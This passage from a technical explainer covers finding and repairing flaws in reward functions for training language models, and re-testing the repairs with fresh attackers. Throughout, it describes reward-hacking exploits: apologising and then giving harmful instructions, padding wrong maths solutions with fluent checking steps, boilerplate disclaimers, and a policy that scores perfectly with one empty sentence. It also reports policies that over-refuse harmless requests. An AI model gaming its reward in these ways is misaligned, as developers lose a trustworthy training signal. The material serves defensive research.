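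The repaired verifiers also passed fewer honest attempts, 65.2 per cent compared with 76.1 per cent before the repairs. On one task, debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with reference calculations. The comparison blocked faked results but also rejected valid solutions that had changed the model's objective.

Some of the fall in attack success may come from the verifiers becoming stricter in general. If their strictness had increased only as much for exploits as for honest solutions, known exploits would still have succeeded about 43 per cent of the time and fresh attacks about 34 per cent. General strictness could therefore explain most of the improvement on known exploits, but only about a quarter of the improvement on fresh attacks.

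The solver missed this partly because it tried each edit only once. Suppose an edit rejects 30 per cent of honest solutions and the solver otherwise always succeeds. One attempt would miss the problem 70 per cent of the time, while ten attempts with independent solutions would miss it about 3 per cent of the time ($0.7^{10}\approx 0.03$).

### Learning a correction to a written reward

Sometimes a developer can recognise bad conduct but can't write a rule to exclude it. For these cases, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes a method between editing and retraining, which keeps the written reward $\hat r$ and adds a correction $g$, a neural network that learns from preferences.

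Each round begins by training a policy on the current reward. People then compare runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. If the trained policy exploits the reward, the comparison is likely to show it. The correction learns from all the comparisons so far by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\hat r+g)+\lambda_1\,\underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\,\underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[g(\tau^+)^2\big].$$

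The first term is the usual loss for preference pairs. The second discourages changes to both runs, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, of any pair that the written reward already ranks correctly. The third discourages changes to the preferred run $\tau^+$ of any pair that the written reward ranks wrongly.

For example, suppose the written reward gives an exploit 10 points and a better run 6. Subtracting 5 from the exploit's reward or adding 5 to the better run's would correct the order equally well. The third term adds a penalty of $25\lambda_2$ for the addition and none for the subtraction, so the correction learns to lower the exploit's reward. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over time, so later preferences can override this bias.

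The paper tests the method in four simulations, each with a known reward flaw. In one, self-driving cars earn reward for high average speed and learn to block a motorway's entrance ramp so nobody else can merge. The others involve pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a robot that waters tomatoes. After two rounds, the method's policies were clearly better than those of every rival method in three simulations. In the traffic simulation, they tied with policies whose reward came from preferences alone. Some rival methods eventually caught up, but they needed more preferences, and their results were often unstable. The method did worse and became less stable in all four simulations when the ordinary preference loss replaced the three-term one.

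The preferences came from the true reward with some random noise, not from people, so the savings in human effort are a projection. The correction can also have flaws. When the researchers trained policies for longer on the repaired rewards, performance held up or improved for traffic and the pandemic, but eventually declined for insulin.

The simulations did not involve a language model, but the method would suit some flaws in a safety reward better than others. It should quickly lower the score of an apology followed by harmful instructions. A persuasive reply that AlphaAlign's phrase search overlooks needs a higher score, and the third term works against this at first. That may only slow the repair, since the method still did best on the insulin task, where the written reward undervalued good treatment because of its cost.

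### From safety rules to a score

For conduct that a program can't check, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a grader model marks as met or unmet. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an early version at OpenAI. For their experiments, they split a simplified set of example rules into simple statements, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply contains disallowed content". For a prompt $p$ and reply $c$, the total reward is

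$$R(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c),$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Most of the features $\phi_i$ are the grader's estimates of the probability that a statement is true. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights $w_i$ so that replies ranked in the order the rules required, which took a few minutes on a laptop.

They compared this with a reward model trained on people's safety ratings. The first policy trained on those ratings refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless requests in the data came with a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model had learned to score refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The team had to add more of these refusals to the data and train again. With written rules, a developer could have lowered the weight on refusing harmless requests instead.

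Human evaluators judged 97.3 per cent of the replies from the rule-trained policy free of disallowed content, compared with 100 per cent for the policy trained on corrected ratings. The rule-trained policy refused 3.0 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 15.3 per cent. The rules therefore reduced over-refusal but made the policy somewhat less safe. They also required a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6 per cent of the statements correctly, but the next largest judged only 74.8 per cent correctly.

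### Repairing one line of a rubric

Suppose a rubric for harmful requests contains this line:

> **Before:** The reply states that it cannot help with the request.

An apology followed by harmful instructions meets this criterion. The repair is to describe what the designers wanted instead of the wording that usually accompanies it:

> **After:** No part of the reply gives the harmful help requested.

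The new line should replace the old one. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps both and averages them.

| Reply to a harmful request | Old line | New line | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe redirection without a refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Apology, then harmful instructions | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmful instructions only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With both lines, the exploit ties with a safe redirection. Taking the lower of the two marks would leave them tied at 0. Replacing the line ranks all four replies correctly if the developer's rules treat refusal and safe redirection as equally good.

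The new line doesn't discourage over-refusal, so harmless requests still need their own criterion. The one in AlphaAlign's formula has a different flaw, because its phrase search counts "I'm sorry" as a refusal. If a user asks for a letter of apology, a good answer will probably contain those words.

### How policies exploit rubrics

Graders often give credit when a reply meets only part of a criterion. Developers can avoid this error by giving each requirement its own line, for example one for refusing and another for giving no harmful help. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, then had three stronger models check the grader's marks. They found 53,447 cases in which the grader had marked a criterion as met and all three stronger models disagreed. In 32.9 per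 cent of these, the criterion had two parts and the reply met only one.

A better grader also helps. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that the three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much more accurate grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

But even perfect grading can't make up for missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the better grader. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate.

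The likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward including something, while 8.6 per cent went to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. This affects safety criteria too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites a line from these rubrics that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider before acting. A policy can meet it by adding the same disclaimer to every answer, even when the rest of the answer is dangerous. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would help, so the explanation rests on correlations.

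### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also look for such gaps before training. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker writes a reply that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the bad reply now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

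Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of replies in which one was known to be better. The repairs raised accuracy from 70.1 to 77.1 per cent across nine test sets, and from 89.9 to 91.6 per cent on the safety set. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most repairs probably rewrote existing criteria.

The attacker has to write an actual reply. In a version where it only described possible defects, safety accuracy fell to 88.2 per cent, worse than with no repair. Rules against imagined defects can penalise good replies.

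The test for accepting a revision could be stricter. If a rubric has five criteria, a bad reply that now fails one still scores 0.8, while a mediocre but safe reply might score 0.6. The system would accept the revision even though the bad reply still scores higher. A better test would also require the bad reply to score below replies that people have already judged acceptable.

### Changing the formula

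In other cases the individual scores are right but the formula combines them badly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the formula for GPT-5. Its earlier training rewarded models for correctly deciding whether to refuse, which made their decisions depend on how a request was worded. OpenAI's o3 gave detailed instructions for setting off a pyrotechnic device when the request sounded technical, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same details.

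The new reward for a reply is

$$r=h\,s,$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both from 0 to 1. Offering a safe alternative counts as helpful. An apology followed by seriously harmful instructions has $s=0$ and earns nothing, however helpful the instructions are. OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on the new reward was safer on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, about as safe on openly malicious ones, and more helpful overall.

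The product still allows some helpfulness to make up for a minor violation. A reply with $h=0.9$ and $s=0.5$ scores 0.45, more than a fully safe redirection with $h=0.4$. If the redirection is better under the developer's rules, squaring the safety score corrects the order. The first reply then scores $0.9\times 0.5^2\approx 0.23$, while the redirection still scores 0.4 because squaring doesn't change the scores of fully safe replies.

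### What carries over from code to safety

The hacker-fixer loop works well on code partly because programs can check many results automatically. For example, an impossible speedup is enough to expose a hack in a GPU program. But deciding whether a reply gives harmful help usually takes a judge, and the judge's false alarms can lead the fixer to ban good replies.

Programs can partly score an agent's safety, because they can check which tools it used and what it did with them. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a rubric in which programs check every criterion except whether the agent refused. The rubric lowered an eight-billion-parameter model's average risk score on four safety tests from 52.7 to 15.9 per cent, while a simpler rule-based reward lowered it to 24.2 per cent. The rubric-trained model's score for using tools correctly also fell, from 83.7 to 79.5.

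That reward also needed a repair, because a policy could satisfy the safety criteria by leaving out its reasoning. Loye and colleagues therefore subtracted 0.6 points when the reasoning was empty. Like GPT-Red's filters, this penalty leaves the original criteria unchanged. A policy could avoid the penalty by writing one meaningless sentence, and the cause of the problem would then remain.

The solver's role may be the most useful part of the loop to copy for chatbots. If the solver writes only flat refusals to harmful requests, the fixer can ban safe redirections without anyone noticing, just as it banned a standard way of loading GPU code. The solver should write refusals, redirections and partial answers, as well as full answers to harmless requests that look dangerous. People need to approve these replies once, and the developer can then rescore them after every edit.

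A pool of lines shared across categories could also help, since a line such as "no part of the reply gives the harmful help requested" applies to fraud as much as to weapons. But what counts as harmful help differs by category, so the developer should test each copied line on approved replies from the new category before keeping it.

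## Testing the repaired reward with fresh attacks

A developer should always replay the exploits used in a repair to check that the repaired reward ranks them correctly. Passing this check proves little, because the attackers found those exploits by searching against the old reward's scores, and a new search may find others. To show that the repair works, the developer has to test it with attacks made after the repair.

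An experiment in *Rainbow Teaming* shows that a model can resist held-out attacks and still be vulnerable to fresh ones. The researchers ran their search 15 times against a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and collected 1,500 attack prompts. They fine-tuned the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs and tested it on those from the other three, which were new to the model but came from attacks on its old version. The success rate of these held-out prompts fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent. But when the researchers ran the search again against the fine-tuned model, the rate reached 39 per cent.

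Published defences show a similar gap. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. These experiments tested models and their defences, but the same reasoning applies to a reward, because a policy in training also searches for new ways to score well.

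### A plan for the re-test

The developer should freeze the repaired reward, set the attack budget and the pass marks in advance, and run each test on both the old reward and the repaired one.

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Replay of old exploits | The repair didn't work, or a later edit undid it |
| Fresh attackers trained against the repaired reward | The flaw survives in another form, or the repair opened a new one |
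| Held-out attackers with a different method or starting model | The repair only stops attackers like those that guided it |
| Held-out types of attack | The repair covers only one kind of exploit |
| Ordinary replies and harmless requests | The repair damaged other rankings or favours refusals |

Fresh attackers should know the full details of the repair, such as the new text of a rubric. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues for this in general, because a resourceful adversary will adapt to any defence. In the Adv-RM experiments, Bukharin and colleagues attacked each repaired reward model afresh, but they used the same method every time, as did ARES in its second round, so neither result shows what a different attacker would find.

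A weak held-out attacker can make a repair look better than it is. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) compared an established attacker with a new one that had to look for other weaknesses each time its target learned to refuse its earlier prompts. They trained one copy of a model on each attacker's prompts, then tested each copy against the other attacker. The established attacker succeeded 0.07 per cent of the time against the copy trained on the new attacker's prompts, while the new attacker succeeded 31.28 per cent of the time against the copy trained on the established attacker's prompts.

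A strong attacker does not need to have trained against the reward it tests. The final jailbreak attacker from Pahwa and colleagues had never trained against WildGuard, but it got past it about three times as often as a fixed set of test prompts did.

Earlier versions of an attacker are also worth keeping. *FORK* (2026) alternated four updates of an attacker with four updates of a guardrail, then tested every attacker against every guardrail. The last attacker did best against the last guardrail, but the second attacker did best against the second-to-last guardrail. These results come from the tasks used in training, so they are useful for choosing attackers but not for estimating success on new tasks.

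To test held-out types, the developer sets aside whole types of attack before making the repair. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) did this with a fine-tuned model and added a control trained on the same number of extra examples without attacks. A developer needs such a control to separate the effect of the attack examples from the effect of more training. Compared with the control, training on text with altered characters lowered the success rate of such attacks by only 5.8 percentage points, and that of related Unicode attacks by 3.7.

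### Matching the test of ordinary quality

Attack success can fall because the target refuses more. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks that adapted to the target's replies succeeded 5.02 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 8.75 per cent against Fable 5.1. But Fable 5 answered only 56.1 per cent of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5.1 answered 76.4 per cent. After the researchers controlled for this difference, the success rates were 9.7 and 12.1 per cent, which suggests that much of Fable 5's apparent advantage came from refusing more often.

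To test a reward on harmless requests, the developer can collect a good answer and a refusal for each request and count how often the reward scores the refusal higher. Suppose the old reward makes this mistake on 20 of 500 requests and the repaired one on 32, a rise of 2.4 percentage points. The repaired reward gets 18 requests wrong that the old one got right, and 6 right that the old one got wrong. Since both rewards scored the same requests, only these 24 changes add uncertainty, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise runs from about 0.5 to 4.3 points. If each reward had been tested on a different sample of 500, with the same error rates, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 5.1 points, and the developer couldn't rule out chance.

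A repair may have reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs even if the interval for the change includes zero. In *Antares-Smaug*, training on all four kinds of attack changed this accuracy by −1.9 points, with an interval from −4.6 to +0.5. If the largest acceptable loss is 2 points, that interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable losses, so the developer needs more test cases to decide whether the repair is acceptable.

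### A stress test for process reward models

The most detailed study of what such re-tests can establish is *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026). It tests attacks on models that score each step of a worked mathematics solution. A formula, usually the mean or the minimum, then combines the step scores into one score $S$ between 0 and 1.

Each attack starts with a correct solution $x$ and applies an edit $\tau$. Let $q$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The exploit gain is

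$$\ell(x,\tau)=\mathbf{1}\{q(x)=1,\ q(\tau(x))=0\}\times\max\big(0,\ S(\tau(x))-S(x)\big).$$

The first factor is 1 only if the edit turned a right answer into a wrong one. If the correct solution scores 0.80, the gain is 0.05 when the wrong one scores 0.85 and zero when it scores 0.75. The definition also works for a safety reward if $q$ records whether a separate judge finds the reply safe, although the judge's mistakes then affect the measured gain.

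Shihab and Afrin used quality-diversity search, which keeps the best attack in each cell of a grid. Their grid has 25 cells, for five kinds of edit at five strengths. The edits add a confident but unjustified conclusion, add checking steps, wrap the wrong answer in formal language, change the final number or repeat the wrong answer. They distinguish three kinds of coverage:

- Visitation coverage is the share of cells in which the search scored at least one valid edit.
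- Exploit coverage is the share in which it found an edit with a gain above a chosen threshold.
- Robustness coverage is the share for which, after the repair, there is a valid upper limit on the gain of every edit in the cell.

A search might visit all 25 cells and find exploits in 10, which gives 100 per cent visitation coverage and 40 per cent exploit coverage. Training on those 10 exploits doesn't produce 40 per cent robustness coverage, because each cell contains many other edits. A fresh search that finds nothing is only evidence for an upper limit on robustness coverage, since a better search might find exploits.

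### Why 96 per cent coverage can leave a serious flaw

To separate coverage from the difficulty of searching, Shihab and Afrin simulated a grid of 576 cells in which they knew the largest possible gain in every cell, scaled so that the highest was 1. They also simulated the repair, which lowered the gain to at most 0.0167 in every cell the search had reached and left the other cells unchanged.

| Cells repaired (%) | Worst remaining gain |
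|---|---|
| 29 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.95 |
| 82 | 0.95 |
| 96 | 0.62 |
| 99.8 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

At 96 per cent coverage, about 23 cells remained uncovered, and one of them had a gain of 0.62. Raising coverage from 55 to 82 per cent had not changed the worst case, because the search had missed the worst cell both times.

Let $\rho$ be the robustness coverage and $\varepsilon$ the upper limit on gains in repaired cells. Let $U$ be the largest gain outside them before the repair, and $\zeta$ the largest increase that the repair caused there. Shihab and Afrin prove that

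$$\text{worst gain}\le\max(\varepsilon,\ U+\zeta),\qquad \text{average over cells}\le\rho\varepsilon+(1-\rho)(U+\zeta).$$

In the simulation $\zeta$ is zero, so at 96 per cent coverage the average severity is at most $0.96\times0.0167+0.04\times0.62$, or about 0.04. This coverage also limits the share of cells above $\varepsilon$ to 4 per cent. Neither limit is very reassuring for training, where a policy moves towards whatever scores highest.

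No formula based on coverage alone can do better for the worst case. Suppose all the cells start with the same gain and a perfect repair reaches every cell but one. The worst gain does not change, even if the grid is so large that coverage is close to 100 per cent.

### What distance adds

A limit on the worst case has to take into account how far an untested attack can be from the nearest tested one. Let $B$ be the set of tested attacks, and let the covering radius $r(B)$ be the greatest distance from any possible attack to its nearest member of $B$. Suppose that after the repair the gain changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a property known as Lipschitz continuity, and that no tested attack gains more than $\varepsilon$. Then

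$$\text{worst gain}\le\varepsilon+L\,r(B).$$

The limit holds because, for any untested attack, the nearest tested attack gains at most $\varepsilon$, and moving from the tested attack to the untested one can add at most $L$ times the distance between them. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, $L=0.5$ and a radius of 0.1, the limit is $0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.07$.

Shihab and Afrin applied the formula to their 25-cell grid, counting two different kinds of edit as at least 1 apart. They estimated $L$ at 0.46 and assumed $\varepsilon=0.02$. The limit was 0.48 whether they tested 5 cells or 20, because at least one kind of edit was still missing, which kept the radius at 1. Testing all 25 reduced the radius to zero and the limit to 0.02.

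They present these figures as diagnostics, not guarantees. Their $L$ is only the largest rate of change they observed, and a distance between cells ignores differences between texts in the same cell. A safety reward would be even harder to bound, since adding "not" to a sentence can turn a warning into an instruction. The theorem is more useful for choosing what to test next, because an attack unlike any tested so far can lower the limit, while another variation on a familiar one usually can't.

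### How padding hides a mistake

The main flaw they found was in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, when it averaged its step scores. Suppose a solution has $k$ steps with a mean score of $\bar r$, and an attacker adds $m$ steps with a mean score of $\bar u$. The new mean is $(k\bar r+m\bar u)/(k+m)$, so the score changes by

$$\frac{k\bar r+m\bar u}{k+m}-\bar r=\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u-\bar r).$$

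The score rises whenever the added steps score above the old average. The minimum can't rise, because the lowest-scoring step is still there.

A correct solution might have four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.80 and a minimum of 0.7. Replacing the last step with a wrong answer that scores 0.3 lowers the mean to 0.70. The attacker then adds six steps of fluent checking that score 0.95 each. This raises the mean by $\tfrac{6}{10}\times0.25=0.15$ to 0.85, which is 0.05 higher than the correct solution's mean. Three added steps would have been enough to exceed it. The minimum is still 0.3, so a reward that uses the minimum ranks the correct solution higher.

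On 107 grade-school problems, the search found 44 exploits with the mean, with a largest gain of 0.294, and one with the minimum. Harmless filler also produced exploits. In a control experiment, all 47 exploits came from the two edits that added steps, and none from the three that only corrupted the solution. On harder problems, the minimum reduced the number of exploits by less, from 41 to 19, but its largest gain was only 0.020, compared with 0.232 for the mean.

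Counts can also overstate a reward's flaws. A second reward model had exploits in every cell, 645 in all with the mean, but none gained more than 0.005. A re-test should therefore report how many exploits gain more than a useful margin. For the Qwen model, 16.8 per cent of problems had an exploit when any gain counted, 8.4 per cent when only gains above 0.05 counted, and 2.8 per cent when only gains above 0.2 counted.

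The same arithmetic applies to a safety reward that averages scores over a conversation. If nine turns score 1 and one harmful turn scores 0, the average is 0.9, and further harmless turns raise it.

### The paired repair

Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned the Qwen model on 20 exploits from 53 problems. The loss penalised the model when it scored a wrong solution above, or too close to, the correct one, and another term kept scores on ordinary solutions near their old values. They ran the repair three times with different random seeds, then attacked each repaired model with fresh searches on 54 other problems, using the same budget as before the repair.

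The share of problems with an exploit fell from 0.148 (8 of 54) to between 0.037 and 0.074 (2 to 4 of 54). The worst gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst exploit was still more than half as large as before. An earlier repair with a simpler loss appeared to reduce the number of exploits from 44 to one, but the searches before and after that repair did not match.

The repair also improved ordinary ranking. The chance that the model scored a random correct solution above a random corrupted one rose from 0.884 to between 0.915 and 0.935. Its scores became less accurate as probabilities because they rose for both correct and corrupted solutions. This matters little when training uses only differences between scores, but it would affect a system that accepts every solution above a fixed score.

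### Did diversity help the repair?

Shihab and Afrin repeated the repair with three other sets of attacks: a random set, a set found by trying every cell, and a set of only the strongest attacks. After each repair, exploits remained on 2 of the 54 problems, which was at least as good as the result with the diverse archive. Further training on ordinary solutions alone changed nothing. The improvement therefore came from training on exploits, and the archive's diversity added no measurable benefit.

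The quality-diversity search itself had no advantage on this grid either. It had 45 tries per problem and the grid had only 25 cells, so a program could try them all. Trying them all found exploits in 12 cells, compared with 10 for the search.

This counts against the claim that diverse attacks make better repair data, but diversity had little chance to help in this test because all 20 exploits in the archive came from one kind of edit, adding checking steps. When a reward has one main flaw, any set of attacks that exploits it will probably be enough to repair it. Diversity should matter more when a reward has several flaws and some are hard to find, as may be true of a safety reward, but this experiment provides no evidence of that. Shihab and Afrin claim only that the archive makes it easier to see what a search has covered.

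Two further tests were too weak to show how well the repair works against new kinds of attack. The first was meant to hold out one kind of edit, but every exploit available for the repair was of that kind, so there was nothing left to train on. The second used reworded attacks, but the new wording had fooled even the original model on only 3.7 per cent of problems, so its failure against the repaired model would be weak evidence that the repair had helped.

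### Training a policy as the last attacker

A reward can resist direct attacks and still fail in training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen model with the minimum as its scoring rule. They searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the 100-token string lowered the average score from 0.287 to 0.245, so the attack failed.

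They then trained a small policy on the reward. Within 100 training steps, its score reached 1.0 and its accuracy fell to zero. It answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so no step in the answer scores low. Shihab and Afrin's search would not have counted this exploit, because it treats an edit without a readable answer as a failed attempt.

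Taking the minimum blocks padding but can reward saying nothing, just as a safety reward without a penalty for over-refusal can reward refusing everyone. A re-test should include a short training run in which a separate judge reads the policy's replies.

### What a clean result proves

If a fresh attacker fails in 300 independent tries, its success rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but this limit doesn't apply to any other attacker. More generally, the limit after $n$ failed tries is

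$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Bringing it down to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tries.

An exploit rate of 1 per cent is still high for a reward. If a policy wrote an exploit in one reply out of 1,000, there would be about a 74 per cent chance that a sample of 300 replies contained none. Over a training run of 100,000 replies, the policy would write it about 100 times even before training made it more common.

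The tries also have to be independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that many test prompts are variations on a few templates. If each template produces $m$ prompts whose results have a correlation of $c$, the effective sample size is roughly $n/(1+(m-1)c)$. For 300 prompts from 12 templates ($m = 25$) and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is $300/3.4$, or about 88, and the upper limit rises to about 3.3 per cent.

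If the attacker learns from each attempt, the sample is smaller still, because the whole campaign counts as one trial. If three separate campaigns make 300 attempts in total and all three fail, the upper limit on a campaign's chance of success is $1-0.05^{1/3}$, or 63 per cent.

A few campaigns can be informative if the attacker is good at finding the flaw. Attacks on the old reward can check this. Suppose campaigns succeed against the old reward 90 per cent of the time, and would appear to succeed against a sound reward 10 per cent of the time because of judging errors. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the repair worked as if the flaw survived unchanged. Two independent failures would raise the odds that the repair worked from even to 81 to 1. But this calculation applies only to a flaw that is as easy to find as the old one.

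Running the attack on a reward with a known flaw also catches broken tests. Shihab and Afrin found no exploits in a third reward model, then noticed that their program couldn't read its scores and had recorded zero every time, so they excluded the result.

### Accepting, revising or withdrawing a repair

Before the re-test, the developer should set the largest exploit gain and the largest loss of ordinary quality it will accept. It then uses the results to make one of three decisions.

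| Decision | When to make it |
|---|---|
| Accept | The old exploits fail. Fresh and held-out attackers that reliably broke the old reward find no gain above the limit. The confidence intervals for ordinary quality and over-refusal exclude an unacceptable loss. In a short training run, the judge's ratings rise with the score. |
| Revise | An attacker finds another form of the flaw, a held-out type of attack still works, or the repair causes a side effect that more data or a narrower edit could correct. |
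| Withdraw | The repair opens a worse flaw than the one it closed, or it causes an unacceptable loss of quality that revision doesn't remove. |

If a confidence interval is too wide to tell whether the reward needs revising, the developer should run more tests before changing it. With a gain limit of 0.1, the paired repair of the Qwen model would need revising, because its worst remaining gain was at least 0.177. The KernelBench verifier that rejected every honest solution would also need revising.

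Once an attacker's exploits have guided a change to the reward, that attacker is no longer held out, and the next re-test needs a different one. A developer who expects several rounds of repair should therefore keep some strong attackers in reserve and save at least one for testing the final version.

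## Limiting over-optimisation against the repaired reward

A reward that passes its re-test is still a proxy for what its designers want, and training optimises against it harder than the attackers did. Each update builds on the last, and as the policy changes, it writes replies unlike those the developer used to train and test the reward.

Random errors alone are enough to make a score misleading. Suppose a reply's score is its true value $X$ plus an unrelated error $Z$. Choosing the replies that score highest then selects partly for value and partly for lucky errors. If both are normally distributed, the share of a gain in score that is real is

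$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When the true reward and the error have equal variances, half of the gain in score is real. A repair that halves the variance of the error raises the share to two-thirds. In this simple case, the true reward never falls, however long training continues, but it rises more slowly than the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the formula for this case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but in their experiments the true reward eventually fell. A real reward model's errors must therefore be worse than the simple case assumes among the replies it scores highest.

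### The over-optimisation law

Measuring the fall in true reward takes many judgements, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used those labels to train smaller reward models with between three million and three billion parameters. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

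Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, so that it measures how far training has moved the policy. Under reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score since the start of training followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constant $a$ describes how much the policy gains early on, and $b$ how strongly the reward model's errors pull the true reward down later. At the peak the slope, $a-b-b\ln d$, is zero, so

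$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R(d^*)=b\,d^*.$$

The table shows the true reward for $a=1$ and two invented values of $b$.

| Distance $d$ | True reward, $b=0.5$ | True reward, $b=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 4.5 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 7.4 | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| 12.2 | −3.05 | 0.00 |

Cutting $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak in true reward from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. The true reward still falls beyond the peak, and at a distance of 12.2 it is back where it started. A developer who trained that far because they trusted the better reward would end up with a lower true reward than if they had used the worse one and stopped at 2.7.

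In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had a lower $b$ and almost the same $a$. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. The experiments did not include repaired rewards, so a lower $b$ after a repair is only a plausible guess. The closest evidence comes from Adv-RM, whose repair prolonged the policy's improvement much more than it raised the peak.

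*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

However, a safe distance for one training method may be wrong for another. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which writes $n$ replies and keeps the one that scores highest, followed a different formula, $d(a-bd)$. It reached and passed its peak at a much lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning did.

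### What more preference data buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful distance depends on the amount of preference data. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence the policy may use, and $\sigma$ the spread of true reward among replies. Let $p$ be the chance that a given reply is relevant to a given prompt. In their model the best possible gain is roughly

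$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ reaches $\log(pM)$, moving further from the starting model can't help, because the comparisons hold no more information about which replies are better. With $pM=1{,}000$, the useful KL divergence is about 6.9 and the gain is at most $3.7\sigma$. A thousand times as much data doubles the useful divergence to 13.8 and raises the maximum gain to $5.3\sigma$.

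Aouad and colleagues tested this using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best true reward grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as predicted, although $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. They chose among a fixed model's replies or reweighted them, and did not train a policy.

A well-chosen pair probably helps far more than a random one, since Adv-RM's repair used only about 1,000 exploit pairs. By the formula above, adding that many to 100,000 ordinary pairs would bring almost no benefit, because $\log M$ would rise by only 0.01. But the proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the replies' true rewards, whereas attackers search for replies that the reward ranks wrongly.

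### Retraining the reward in rounds

A developer can collect new judgements at the peak, retrain the reward model and train the policy again instead of stopping there. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but in this study a seven-billion-parameter gold model again took the place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million.

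In each round, the latest policy wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better reply in each pair. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model on these choices and trained a policy on that reward model for 6,000 steps. They varied three parts of this procedure.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Data for the reward model | The latest round only, all rounds together, or a sample from all rounds |
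| Reward for the policy | The latest reward model, the average or the lowest score of all of them, or one model with their averaged weights |
| Starting point for the policy | The original model, the last round's final policy, or a blend between the last round's start and finish |

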